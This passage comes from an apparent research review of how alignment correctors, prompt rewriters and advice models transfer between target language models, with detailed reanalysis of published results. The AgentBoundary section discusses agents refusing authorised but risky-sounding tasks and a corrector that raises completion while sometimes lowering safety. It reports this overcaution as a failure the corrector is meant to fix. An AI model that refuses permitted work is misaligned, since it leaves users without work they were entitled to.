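A later corrector makes it possible to check how much of the difference between targets comes from headroom. *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained correctors that take a list of objectives, such as "harmless" or "honest", along with the question and answer. The training data came from response pairs in existing preference datasets, with the worse response in each pair treated as the output of an unknown model, rather than from answers collected from the intended targets. The datasets may still have included answers from some of the models that were later tested.

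The experiments paired correctors of three sizes (1.1B, 7B and 13B) with ten targets and measured ten objectives across three datasets. GPT-4 judged how often each target's answers beat a reference answer, with and without correction. The gain is the rate with correction minus the rate without it, which is a different measure from Aligner's net win rate.

Of the 300 results, 299 were positive. The exception was the smallest corrector, which lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's harmlessness win rate by 3.8 points. The 7B and 13B correctors raised it by 19.2 and 21.2 points. Claude 3 Sonnet is a fairly clean test of an unseen target because it came out after two of the three datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. On UltraFeedback, which covers general helpfulness and honesty, the 7B corrector raised Claude 3 Sonnet's win rates by 19 to 22 points.

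Yang, Liu and colleagues found that gains usually shrank as targets within a family grew, and concluded that small correctors struggle with powerful models. For two targets, they published enough to recover the uncorrected scores. These are the averages for the 7B corrector:

| Dataset and target | Win rate alone | With corrector | Gain | Share of headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Llama2-Chat-7B | 15.9% | 49.8% | +33.9 | 40% |
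| UltraFeedback, Llama2-Chat-70B | 37.3% | 63.9% | +26.6 | 42% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama2-Chat-7B | 56.6% | 80.8% | +24.3 | 56% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama2-Chat-70B | 67.5% | 87.6% | +20.0 | 62% |

The last column is based on the assumption that a 100% win rate is attainable. By this measure, the corrector closed slightly more of the gap to 100% for the 70B model than for the 7B model, although it gained fewer points. The 70B model had less room to improve, which is enough to explain its smaller gain even if the corrector handled its answers just as well. Both models belong to the same family, though, so this comparison provides little evidence about a move from Llama to Claude.

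Yang, Liu and colleagues also retrained a 7B Aligner for comparison. On Llama2-Chat-7B, it raised the helpfulness win rate on HH-RLHF from 55.0% to 81.9% and the harmlessness rate from 52.5% to 72.0%, even though they had trained it only on helpfulness labels. This is outside support for Aligner's training recipe, but they reported results for only one target model, so it doesn't replicate the claim that a single corrector works on many models.

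### Correctors that hand the text back

Aligner and MetaAligner write the final answer themselves. Several newer correctors edit the target's text partway through and let the target continue from the edit. As with an advice model, the final answer then depends on how the target responds to the corrector's text, and the limit on how much corrected answers can differ between two targets no longer applies in its simple form.

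*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) corrects the target's output one sentence at a time. The target writes a sentence, the corrector revises it, and the target writes the next sentence as if the revised one were its own. A 2B corrector improved Llama2-70B-Chat's helpfulness by up to 41.2% and its harmlessness by up to 36.0%. Aligner's 7B corrector had improved the same model by only 5.2% and 2.4% on BeaverTails, the dataset that also supplied *Stream Aligner*'s test prompts for these two qualities.

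The comparison suggests that training on a target's own answers helps a lot, because Llama2-70B-Chat supplied training answers for Stream Aligner but not for Aligner. But Lou and colleagues also changed the editing method and the models that wrote the corrections, so the comparison can't isolate the effect. Llama3-8B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-Instruct, their targets for mathematics, also supplied training answers. The improvements on all three models therefore don't test whether the corrector transfers to a model whose answers it wasn't trained on.

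*Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* proposes the Residual Alignment Model, which learns from whole sentences but intervenes at an even finer grain, token by token, as the answer is generated. A customer who receives only finished text from an API couldn't use it that way.

### Correcting an agent before it acts

The most recent target models appear in work on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) trained a 14B corrector that edits an agent's "thought", the short reasoning the agent writes before each action. The unchanged agent then reads the edited thought and chooses its action again.

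The benchmark distinguishes requests that only sound dangerous from those that are actually harmful. In one task, the user asks the agent to "inject a fabricated invoice" into a budget log in a sandbox, for testing. The agent should do this. In the matching task, the user asks in bland office language for an "adjusted" invoice amount and an upload to the company's real financial system, which would falsify the accounts. A model that refuses everything would pass the second task and fail the first. There are 1,000 tasks of each kind, plus 1,000 that are plainly harmless and 1,000 that are plainly harmful.

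Yang, Mi and colleagues tested the corrector on ten setups built on nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3. Completion of the risky-sounding but authorised tasks rose in all ten, by 18.2 points on average. Safety on the disguised harmful tasks rose by 5.4 points on average but fell in two setups, by 0.2 and 0.7 points. They don't name the models that produced the training thoughts, so readers can't tell which gains occurred on those models and which transferred to others.

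How much a target gained depended on both its room to improve and its ability to act on the correction. GPT-5.5 started at 28.7% on the authorised tasks and gained 29.1 points, while Kimi K3 started at 58.7% and gained 9.7. SmolLM3-3B started lowest, at 4.6%, but gained only 6.0 points. It's a small model that completed hardly any tasks of any kind, so it lacked the skill to follow the corrected thoughts.

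The two headline measures also leave out a drop in safety. GPT-5.5's score on the disguised harmful tasks stayed at 99.5%, but its safety score over all 4,000 tasks fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. Roughly 150 more runs were judged unsafe, all on the other three kinds of task. The same model showed no such drop inside OpenClaw, a separate agent framework.

Yang, Mi and colleagues also tested another group's corrector, the released 7B version of Thought-Aligner, on four of their models. Thought-Aligner, by Changyue Jiang and colleagues, introduced the method of editing thoughts. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of authorised tasks completed, and the second is the safety score on disguised harmful tasks.

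| Target | No corrector | Untrained corrector | Thought-Aligner 7B | New 14B corrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7 / 99.5 | 46.7 / 87.6 | 32.6 / 99.7 | 57.8 / 99.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6 / 91.2 | 56.4 / 89.7 | 51.6 / 95.2 | 58.9 / 95.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.7 / 87.2 | 38.9 / 88.6 | 45.3 / 90.7 | 55.6 / 97.0 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 38.5 / 83.5 | 41.9 / 83.9 | 37.3 / 88.7 | 50.8 / 94.1 |

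Thought-Aligner improved safety on all four models, by between 0.2 and 5.2 points. Its effect on authorised work varied much more, from a gain of 21.6 points on Qwen to a loss of 1.2 on Nemotron. This test of a finished corrector on recent models, run by people who didn't build it, supports some transfer of safety. However, the testers were promoting a competing corrector. They had designed the benchmark, and only their corrector had been trained for its goal. Their corrector's larger gains therefore don't show that Thought-Aligner had become less effective on newer models.

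As a control, passing GPT-5.5's thoughts through a model not trained as a corrector raised GPT-5.5's completion rate by 18 points and cut its safety score by 12 points. Some of a corrector's benefit can come from merely interrupting the agent and restating its thoughts, so a gain over the target model alone doesn't prove that the corrector's training has transferred. On GPT-5.5, the new corrector's training added 11.1 points to completion and 11.9 points to safety over the control.

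### Correcting answers that were already good

As target models improve, correctors more often need to leave good answers alone. Net win rates are a poor measure of how well they do this. Llama2-70B-Chat's 5.2% gain on BeaverTails could mean that the corrector improved 5% of answers and left the rest unchanged, or that it improved 53% and made 47% worse.

In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, the 13B corrector makes a good answer harder to read without making it safer. A user mentions having built a shelf from odd parts, and Llama2-70B-Chat congratulates them and offers help. The corrector copies the opening, repeats the offer, and adds a long, barely grammatical sentence about supporting people in their goals.

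Repeated correction can have a similar effect. Lou and colleagues found that after a certain number of rounds, harmlessness kept rising but helpfulness fell because the answers became too wordy. A team that monitored only harmlessness would miss this decline.

Developers have tried to prevent over-correction mainly by teaching correctors when to copy the original text. Yang, Liu and colleagues gave MetaAligner a warm-up like Aligner's and also trained it on pairs of equally good responses. Removing the training on equal pairs from the 7B corrector lowered its average win rate by about 3.5 points on both datasets they checked, while removing the warm-up lowered it by less than 1 point. Yang, Mi and colleagues included thoughts that were already safe and useful in their training data, with the original thought as the correct output. *MirrorGuard* (2026), a corrector for agents that operate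 a computer, has a standing instruction to repeat a safe and helpful thought word for word.

The amount of editing may also be adjustable after training. Ji and colleagues found a direction in the corrector's internal activations that corresponds to correcting instead of copying. Adding or subtracting it moved the corrector smoothly between reproducing the original answer and rewriting it heavily. A team with a stronger new target could in principle use this to reduce the editing without retraining. But Ji and colleagues used the adjustment to study how the corrector works, and didn't test whether it would preserve the gain on a new model.

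## Experiments with prompt rewriters and advice models

Unlike correctors, prompt rewriters and advice models leave the final answer to the target, so there is less theoretical reason to expect them to work on a new target. Researchers have moved several of them between targets, and the new target usually did better with the advisor than without it. It is less clear how much of that improvement comes from the advisor's training.

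The experiments measured general answer quality, how well answers matched a user's preferences, and performance on tasks such as coding and translation. None reported a separate safety score.

### A rewriter trained on preferences

Cheng and colleagues built their 2023 prompt rewriter, BPO, from four public datasets that pair a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. ChatGPT compared the two answers and rewrote the prompt to ask for whatever made the better one better. The team then trained Llama 2 7B Chat on about 14,000 of the resulting pairs of original and rewritten prompts. They didn't check during training whether the new prompts improved a target model's answers. The rewriter therefore had no direct way to adapt to one target's quirks, but it also couldn't learn which rewrites a target would handle badly.

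They tested the rewriter on 732 prompts from four sets. GPT-4 judged whether each target model gave a better answer to the rewritten prompt or to the original. The gain is a net win rate, as in the *Aligner* experiment, averaged over the four sets. As a check, they repeated the judging with Claude.

| Target | Gain, GPT-4 as judge | Gain, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +22.0 | +19.3 |
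| text-bison (Google) | +20.5 | +14.3 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | +12.9 | +8.5 |
| GPT-4 | +10.1 | +9.2 |
| Claude 2 | +8.8 | +7.1 |

Five open models from the Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna families gained between 13.1 and 18.5 points with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained the most of all. The rewrites may have suited it best because it is the model behind the version of ChatGPT that wrote the training prompts, but text-bison, from another company, gained almost as much.

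Many of the individual results are too small to distinguish from chance. On Dolly, a set of 200 human-written prompts, Claude 2's answers to the rewritten prompts won 89 comparisons (44.5%) and lost 85 (42.5%). Chance alone could move that 2-point difference by about 13 points in either direction. By the same rough calculation, 11 of the 20 results behind the GPT-4 column fall within the range of chance, including all four for Claude 2. Still, all 20 are positive, which would be very unlikely if the rewriter had no effect.

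The gains also varied widely between test sets, which the averages don't show. GPT-4 gained 28 points on Dolly but only 2 to 6.3 points on the other three sets, and the pattern was the same with Claude as the judge. People using GPT-4 for requests unlike Dolly's might have seen little benefit.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how much the training contributed. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve prompts without showing it better and worse answers, and used those prompts on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The gain was 4.6 points instead of 22.0, and on one test set the answers became clearly worse, winning 36.9% of comparisons and losing 55.6%. Most of the benefit on this target therefore came from the preference data. They didn't run this comparison on the other targets, so the results don't show whether the benefit from the preference data carried over to Claude or text-bison.

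### The same rewriter after further training of the target

Providers often update a model by training it further on human preferences. Cheng and colleagues' experiment resembles such an update, although they designed it to show that their rewriter could be combined with preference training. They trained two Vicuna models with PPO and DPO, two standard methods for learning from preferences, and attached the unchanged rewriter to the trained models.

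| Target | Gain before further training | Gain after PPO | Gain after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | +18.5 | +14.8 | +12.8 |
| Vicuna 13B | +13.1 | +12.3 | +11.2 |

With GPT-4 as the judge, the rewriter still helped after every update, but less each time. With Claude as the judge, the gain shrank in three of the four cases and grew from 12.8 to 14.0 points in the fourth.

The decline may have occurred because the PPO training drew on the same four datasets as the rewriter, and so taught the models to do some of what the rewriter's prompts specify even without those prompts. The updated models probably didn't understand the prompts any less well. An update that trained the models towards something else, such as shorter answers, could have had a different effect.

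### A rival's test of the rewriter

*PAS* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested the BPO rewriter and its own system, also called PAS, on six targets. The PAS system leaves the user's prompt intact and adds a short hint, so it is an advice model. In one example, a user asks how many birds are on the ground after someone shoots one of ten birds in a tree, and PAS adds a warning that the question contains a logical trap.

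PAS was trained on about 9,000 prompts from public chat logs. A language model wrote a hint of up to about 30 words for each prompt, and poor hints were regenerated in a second pass. As with BPO, the training signal did not include any target model's answers.

The tests were Arena-Hard, which uses difficult prompts, and AlpacaEval 2.0, which covers everyday instructions. AlpacaEval has an ordinary score and a length-controlled score that corrects for judges' preference for longer answers. The average changes below give the three scores equal weight. For Llama 3 70B with BPO, the paper reports an average change of +1.59, but the average calculated from its scores is +4.89.

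| Target | BPO, average change | PAS, average change | PAS, length-controlled score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | +2.93 | +7.37 | +1.52 |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview, November 2023 | +2.63 | +7.85 | +3.63 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | +2.79 | +11.46 | +10.13 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | −0.32 | +4.61 | +4.01 |
| Qwen2-72B | −1.46 | +7.67 | +5.07 |
| Llama 3 70B | +4.89 | +9.05 | +6.10 |

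BPO lowered the average score of two targets. Qwen2-72B did worse on all three measures, with most of the loss on Arena-Hard, where it fell from 48.1 to 44.4. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved slightly on AlpacaEval but fell from 18.9 to 15.9 on Arena-Hard. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the rewriter is unstable. However, they give no margins of error and were promoting a competitor to BPO. The small average losses are therefore weak evidence that BPO harms either model.

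GPT-3.5 Turbo had the largest gain in BPO's own tests but a slight loss here. BPO's judges compared two answers from the same target, whereas Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare each target with a fixed reference model. A weak target could improve a good deal and still lose most comparisons with the reference model. That would explain a small gain, but not a three-point fall on Arena-Hard. The difficulty of the prompts may explain the fall, since Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their rewriter hadn't learned how to improve mathematical prompts. The rewriter also sometimes made requests too specific or dropped part of the context.

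PAS improved all six targets on all three measures, but its average gain was 14.4 points on the ordinary AlpacaEval score and only 5.2 on the length-controlled version. The difference was largest for GPT-4 Turbo, the newest of the OpenAI targets. PAS raised the model's ordinary score by 19.2 points, its length-controlled score by 1.5 and its Arena-Hard score by 0.3. PAS seems mainly to have made GPT-4 Turbo's answers longer.

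The gains also depended on the model used to build PAS. The results above are for a version based on Qwen2-7B. For a fairer comparison with BPO, Zheng and colleagues built another from a 7B Llama 2 model. Its hints lowered GPT-4 Turbo's Arena-Hard score from 76.6 to 73.5 and its length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 55.0 to 54.0, but raised its ordinary AlpacaEval score enough to increase the average by 4 points. A team that looked only at the average could therefore choose this advisor for its strongest model without noticing that it worsens answers to difficult questions.

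### Training an advisor on the target's results

Asawa and colleagues train the advisor on the results of its own advice, whereas BPO and PAS learn from examples of good prompts or hints. For each training problem, the advisor writes several pieces of advice. The target answers once with each, and a scoring rule gives every answer a reward. Training makes advice that led to above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. This method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), needs only the text of the target's answers and their rewards.

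The scoring rule depends on the task. For a coding agent, they wanted fewer steps without fewer solved problems, so an unsolved problem earned nothing and a solved one earned

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps) / 40

with a limit of 40 steps. Solving a problem in 20 steps earns 0.75, and solving it in 10 earns 0.875. Any solution is worth more than a quick failure.

On tax problems, the three-step design, in which the advisor comments on the target model's first attempt, worked better than the two-step design, in which the advisor sees only the task. Asawa and colleagues say that starting from an attempt guards against harmful advice and reduces the advisor's job to checking. The three-step design also doubles the number of calls to the target model during use.

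In the multi-turn design for longer tasks, the coding advisor gives advice at the start, sees what the target did over the next five steps, and then advises again. Another version let the target decide when to ask for advice, but frontier models rarely asked, so an advisor that waits for requests would have little effect on them, however good its advice was.

The advisors were small Qwen models. Asawa and colleagues trained them with inexpensive targets and then attached them, unchanged, to stronger or unrelated ones.

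| Task and measure | Target | Alone | With advisor | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes, % correct | GPT-4.1 mini (training target) | 64.8 | 76.8 | +12.0 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 67.2 | 85.6 | +18.4 |
| Kalamang translation, chrF | GPT-4o mini (training target) | 33.1 | 45.8 | +12.7 |
| | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 | +1.6 |
| | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 40.2 | 45.1 | +4.9 |
| Review length, reward from 0 to 1 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.433 | 0.836 | +0.403 |
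| Coding, average steps (fewer is better) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (training target) | 19.1 | 14.4 | −4.7 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 | −5.4 |
| | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 | −1.0 |

The chrF metric scores a translation by the character sequences it shares with a reference. The review-length advisor was also trained with GPT-4o mini, which reached a reward of 0.94 with the advisor's help.

The advisors improved results in all six transfers. Three were to a stronger model from the same company, and three were to another company's model. The models are much more recent than those in the BPO and PAS tests, with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro dating from late 2025.

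The tax result is the largest accuracy gain, but it rests on only 25 test problems. All the tax scores are multiples of 0.8 points, which is consistent with five runs over the same 25 problems. Repeated runs reduce the randomness in the target's answers but don't add problems. The transferred gain of 18.4 points equals fewer than five problems. It exceeds the native gain by 6.4 points, or fewer than two problems, so it doesn't show that the advisor worked better with GPT-5.2 than with the model it trained with.

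The coding figures also need a correction. The advisor reduced Gemini 3 Pro's steps from 31.7 to 26.3, or about 17%, not the 24.6% stated in the paper's abstract. The 24.6% figure matches the reduction for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the training target, which went from 19.1 steps to 14.4. GPT-5's steps fell by about 12%. The share of solved problems stayed about the same for all three models. The advisor saved Gemini 3 Pro more steps than it saved Gemini 2.5 Flash (5.4 versus 4.7) but a smaller percentage, so which model benefited more depends on the measure.

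The coding problems used for training and testing all came from one Python library, Tenacity, so some of the advice may have been about where things are in that library. Such advice would transfer easily to a new target model working on the same code but would be useless on other code.

### Headroom in the translation results

On raw gains, the translation advisor seems to have lost most of its effect. It added 12.7 points to GPT-4o mini and 1.6 to GPT-5, or 13% as much. But GPT-5 was already close to the human expert's score of 51.6, and Asawa and colleagues attribute the smaller gain partly to this. Dividing each gain by the distance to the expert's score gives a different picture:

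| Target | Gain | Distance to 51.6 | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12.7 | 18.5 | 69% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 4.9 | 11.4 | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 30% |

By this measure, the advisor was 43% as effective on GPT-5 as on GPT-4o mini, not 13%, and 63% as effective on Claude 4.5 Haiku. Headroom accounts for much of the decline, but not all of it.

These percentages are correct only if 51.6 is the best attainable score, but that is one person's result, and a model could in principle beat it. If the best attainable score were 60, the advisor would close 47% of the gap for GPT-4o mini, 25% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 12% for GPT-5, and it would appear about a quarter as effective on GPT-5 as on GPT-4o mini. Where nobody knows the best attainable score, as with essay quality, this method can't determine the size of the loss.

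The three targets rank in the same order under either ceiling, and that order goes against the expectation that an advisor loses less when the new target is closely related to the old one. GPT-5 comes from the same company as GPT-4o mini, but the advisor helped Claude 4.5 Haiku more. On coding, the target from the same company gained more in relative terms, although GPT-5 finishes in about eight steps, which leaves few to save. With two or three targets per task, the effect of how closely the models are related can't be separated from the effect of how good the targets already were.

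Advice also narrows the range of the three models' scores, from 33.1–46.2 to 45.1–47.8. One would expect this if the advisor mostly supplies knowledge of Kalamang that the stronger models already have. In that case, the smaller gain on GPT-5 would have little to do with its ability to follow the advice.

### Advice fitted to one target

Some of the loss seems to come from advice that suits the training target specifically. On GPT-5, the advisors for review length and for worked mathematics solutions did well, but not as well as on GPT-4o mini. Asawa and colleagues explain that the advice is "especially tailored to elicit desired responses" from GPT-4o mini, and that a trained advisor naturally gives the largest gains on the target it trained with. Their tax results are an exception, though with only 25 problems this may be chance.

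The review-length task shows what tailoring could consist of. The reward for a review is

reward = 1 / (1 + |actual length − preferred length| / preferred length)

so a 12-word review for someone who wants 10 words earns 0.83. If every review missed by the same proportion, GPT-4o mini's reward of 0.94 would mean missing the preferred length by about 6%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 0.836 would mean missing by about 20%. Without advice, Sonnet's figure would be about 130%.

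Target models differ in how closely they follow a requested length. An advisor trained with a model that tends to write too much can earn more reward by asking for slightly less than the user wants. For Matei, who wanted ten words, the trained advisor asked for "about 8-10". It may have been compensating for such a tendency in GPT-4o mini, though this is a guess. If so, a target without that tendency would write too little when given the same advice.

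Another result supports the view that the advisor learns how to phrase its advice as well as what to say. Asawa and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a fixed prompt listing every user's true preferences, and it still scored lower than with the trained advisor. In a version with 100 users, the fixed prompt raised the reward only from 0.62 to 0.63, while the advisor raised it to 0.85. Part of the advisor's advantage comes from picking out the one preference that matters, which would help any target model. The experiment doesn't separate this benefit from the effect of phrasing that works especially well on GPT-4o mini.

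### How much of the training carries over

In the AgentBoundary experiments, even an untrained corrector changed the targets' scores. Similarly, any reasonable model that summarises a user's history or breaks a problem into steps may help a new target. Researchers have to test the new target with both the trained and the untrained advisor to find out what the training adds.

This comparison comes from *Matryoshka* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024). Its advisor, based on Llama 3 8B Instruct, writes a summary of the user's past behaviour, a list of sub-problems or a plan, depending on the task. The advisor first learns to imitate guidance from a stronger model such as GPT-4. It then tries different guidance on the target, and training favours guidance that led to correct answers over guidance that led to wrong ones. A revised version appeared in 2025 as *Matryoshka Pilot*, but the figures here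 are from the first version.

The advisor for personalisation was trained with GPT-4o mini and then moved to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Three of the tasks come from the LaMP benchmark and ask the target to choose which paper a particular user would cite, which category they would give a news article and which tag they would give a film. The table shows how many points of accuracy optimising the advisor added.

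| Task | GPT-4o mini (training target) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | +2.9 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| News categories | +2.5 | +0.8 | +1.4 |
| Film tags | +3.9 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

On average, the training raised scores by 3.1 points on the advisor's own target model and by about half a point on the other two. For film tags, none of the gain transferred. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 36.8% without an advisor, 50.5% with the unoptimised advisor and 50.4% with the trained one. The usual comparison, between the trained advisor and no advisor, shows a gain of 13.6 points and makes the transfer look successful. That gain came from giving Gemini a summary of the user's history, and training the advisor to improve the summary made no difference.

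The benefit transferred better on two other personalisation tasks. When the target had to predict a user's product ratings, optimising the advisor reduced the average error by 0.029 on GPT-4o mini, 0.048 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.067 on Gemini. Both new targets made larger errors with the unoptimised advisor, which left more room for improvement. When the target had to write headlines in a user's style, ROUGE-1, a standard measure of word overlap, rose by 0.040 on GPT-4o mini and by 0.016 and 0.019 on the other two, so a little under half of the benefit carried over.

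Li and colleagues also trained an advisor for mathematics with GPT-3.5 Turbo and then used it with GPT-4o mini. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, optimising the advisor added 1.5 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.2 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini already scored 95.4% with the unoptimised advisor, so it had little room to improve. On GSM-Hard, a version with more awkward numbers, optimisation added 0.9 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while GPT-4o mini went from 78.0% to 77.9%. A lack of room to improve can't explain this result, because GPT-4o mini still got more than a fifth of the answers wrong. But the gain for GPT-3.5 Turbo was itself under one point, and differences this small could easily be chance.

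Li and colleagues describe the transfer as a success because their advisor beats other methods on the new targets. That is mostly true, and it is useful to a customer choosing between methods. But a customer who has already trained an advisor and is about to change targets needs to know whether it beats an untrained model with a sensible prompt. On the film-tag task, the untrained model would have worked just as well with the new target.

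For the advisors in the large results table above, Asawa and colleagues mainly compare transferred scores with those of the target working alone, so the tax gain on GPT-5.2, for example, includes any benefit from a second attempt at the problem. On GPT-4.1 mini, a second attempt guided by an untrained advisor lowered the score, so the extra attempt doesn't help every target by itself, though it might still have helped a stronger one. The review-length result is harder to attribute to a second attempt, because an untrained advisor can't know what length a particular user prefers.

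### Training for one target more closely

If training can fit an advisor to its target, closer fitting should raise the native gain, which may leave more of a gain to lose when the target changes. Lingam and colleagues compared their method, ExecTune, with training in the style of Asawa and colleagues, using a guide with 1.7 billion parameters for both. The target was Claude 3.5 Haiku for GSM8K and Claude 3 Haiku for two sets of programming problems, KodCode and HumanEval.

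| Guide | GSM8K | KodCode | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 68.7% | 73.2% |
| Untrained | 73.5% | 72.6% | 79.3% |
| Advisor-style training | 84.6% | 79.3% | 79.9% |
| ExecTune | 93.6% | 84.0% | 91.5% |

ExecTune starts with strategies that the target has already carried out successfully, and then continues with a reward that has several parts:

reward = valid × (R + β + γ · J − κ · max(0, −ΔR))

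Here "valid" is 1 if the guide's strategy is in the required format and 0 otherwise, R is the score of the target's answer, and β is a small bonus for the correct format. J is a judge's rating of the strategy, which drops to 0 if the strategy reveals the answer. ΔR is the gain on that problem, so the last term penalises advice that makes the target do worse. The constants γ and κ are the weights on the judge's rating and the penalty.

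This reward directly discourages the kind of harm that can follow a change of target, but only for the target used in training. A strategy that never makes Claude 3 Haiku's answers worse may still spoil an answer that a stronger model would have got right, and the training does not measure that.

Lingam and colleagues tested each guide only with the target it had trained for, so their scores don't show whether ExecTune's advantage would remain after the target is swapped. They did test a change of task, by training the programming guides on KodCode and also testing them on HumanEval, which was new to them. Compared with the untrained guide, advisor-style training added 6.7 points on KodCode but only 0.6 on HumanEval, which is one problem out of 164. ExecTune added 12.2 points on HumanEval. So a guide fitted more closely to its target can also do better on unfamiliar problems, at least while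 the target stays the same. The experiment gives no evidence that fitting a guide to a target also causes it to fit a particular set of problems.

The wording of the prompt that delivers the advice could also affect what happens with a new target. In ExecTune's tests, the prompt told the target to consider the strategy but left it free to use its own approach. Asawa and colleagues' prompt for reviews told the target to follow the advisor's guidance. A strong target that is free to ignore bad advice has some protection against an outdated advisor. But the target can't judge for itself what length a user prefers, so it would gain nothing from being free to ignore advice about that.

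### Bad advice, irrelevant advice and nothing to add

The coding experiment gives another example of a target following poor advice. An untrained advisor cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's average from 19.1 steps to 13.7, but the share of problems the model solved fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. Training the advisor brought the share back to 61.2%, with an average of 14.4 steps. A team that measured only the number of steps would have preferred the untrained advisor, and could also miss a drop in solved problems after a change of target.

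Irrelevant advice seems to do less damage. Asawa and colleagues took advisors trained on review length and on the style of mathematics solutions, and used them with GPT-4o mini on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Accuracy was essentially unchanged. They also tested an advisor trained on review length with a newer model on mathematics, translation and code, and again found no loss. They had expected this because they thought a stronger model would be better at ignoring irrelevant advice. These tests cover only plainly irrelevant advice. Advice that is on topic but slightly wrong, such as a tax rule that applies to most cases but not this one, would be harder for a target model to ignore.

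They also trained an advisor on MATH-500 itself, but after 20 passes through the data it didn't significantly improve GPT-4o mini's results. They conclude that the advisor had nothing to learn that the target hadn't already learned. An advisor can therefore fail to help even the target it trained with. Advice can still help with some mathematics, since Lingam and colleagues found large gains on easier problems with a different target.

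### Why these results say little about safety

BPO is the only one of these advisors with an explicit safety component. When Cheng and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the training prompts, they told it to make unsafe requests harmless while keeping the topic. In a review of 500 rewritten prompts, they list safety as one of four common kinds of change, but they didn't measure how often the targets' answers became safer. The criteria in the GPT-4 judge's instructions are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, with nothing about harm, so a target could gain 22 points on this test without becoming safer.

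A gain in performance also doesn't show a gain in safety. In the AgentBoundary experiments, GPT-5.5 completed far more authorised tasks with a corrector, but its overall safety score fell. In the tax and book review tasks, the advice helps the target produce what the user wants, a correct refund or a short review, and nothing in the target's training works against it. With a harmful request, the advice may be to refuse while the user asks the target to comply, and different targets may resolve that conflict differently.

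Whether an advisor keeps working with a new target probably depends on the advisor's design. If a prompt rewriter turns a request for a sedative into a question about quieting a dog safely, the target never sees the original request, and almost any competent target should give a harmless answer. An advice model leaves the original request in place and relies on the target to give the advice more weight than the request. Its safety benefit could therefore vary more between targets, even if its benefits for translation and coding carry over well.

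## Experiments moving optimised prompts from one model to another

A prompt tuned for one model is advice that stays the same for every request. The target receives it along with the request, just as it receives the text of an advice model. In the notation used for executability, z is fixed, so replacing the target changes α(s) by exactly q_new(s, z) − q_old(s, z). No advisor generates new text, so any change in the results comes from the target.

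Optimised prompts usually come from automatic prompt optimisation, in which a program repeatedly tries a prompt on training problems, scores the answers and revises the prompt. To study transfer, researchers tune a prompt for each of several models and then run every prompt on every model. In the resulting table, the donor is the model the prompt was tuned for and the recipient is the model that runs it. Cells on the diagonal show native gains, where each model runs its own prompt, and all other cells show transferred gains.

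These tables don't measure the main strength of an advice model, its ability to write different advice for different requests. A fixed prompt can list every user's preferences, but it can't pick out the one that matters for the current request. Optimised prompts also tend to include worked examples and rules about output format, which advice models rarely write, and models may differ more in how they handle these. So the size of a loss in these tables can't be used to estimate how much a trained advisor would lose.

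### Whether a borrowed prompt helps

The least favourable table is in *Surrogate Fidelity*, which covers eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The optimiser GEPA produced a prompt for each model by examining the model's failed answers, writing new prompts in response and keeping those that did best on different subsets of the problems. The task, from the ANLI dataset, was to decide whether one text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Across the 110 pairings of different models, using a prompt optimised for another model lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points compared with the ordinary starting prompt.

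That is fewer than 6 of the 400 test problems. Recipient models gave the same answer with and without the borrowed prompt 90.4% of the time, so a typical prompt changed about 38 answers. If those changes were as likely to help as to hurt, chance could move a single pairing's accuracy by about 3 points in either direction. The average across pairings is less noisy, but the pairings aren't independent, because they share the same problems and eleven prompts. The result is evidence against universality, but it doesn't show that borrowed prompts lower accuracy much.

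In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, optimised prompts helped other models more often than they hurt them. Each model received a board position as text with a list of the legal moves, and solved a puzzle only if it found every move of the solution. The starting prompt was a single sentence asking for the best move, and six optimisers tried to improve it for eight models. Seven models ended up with a changed prompt, and the study then tested each of those prompts on the seven other models. The transferred prompt did better than the starting prompt in 31 of the 49 pairings, worse in 16 and the same in 2.

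Much of that balance comes from one donor, Jev 1.13, which picks from the list of legal moves instead of generating text. Its prompt was the only one that improved all seven other models, by between 0.18 and 3.10 points. Without Jev's row, 24 transfers raised scores and 16 lowered them. The prompt from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but made five of the seven others worse. Lesort and colleagues also chose each donor's prompt by its score on the test puzzles and then measured transfer on the same puzzles, which probably inflates the results a little.

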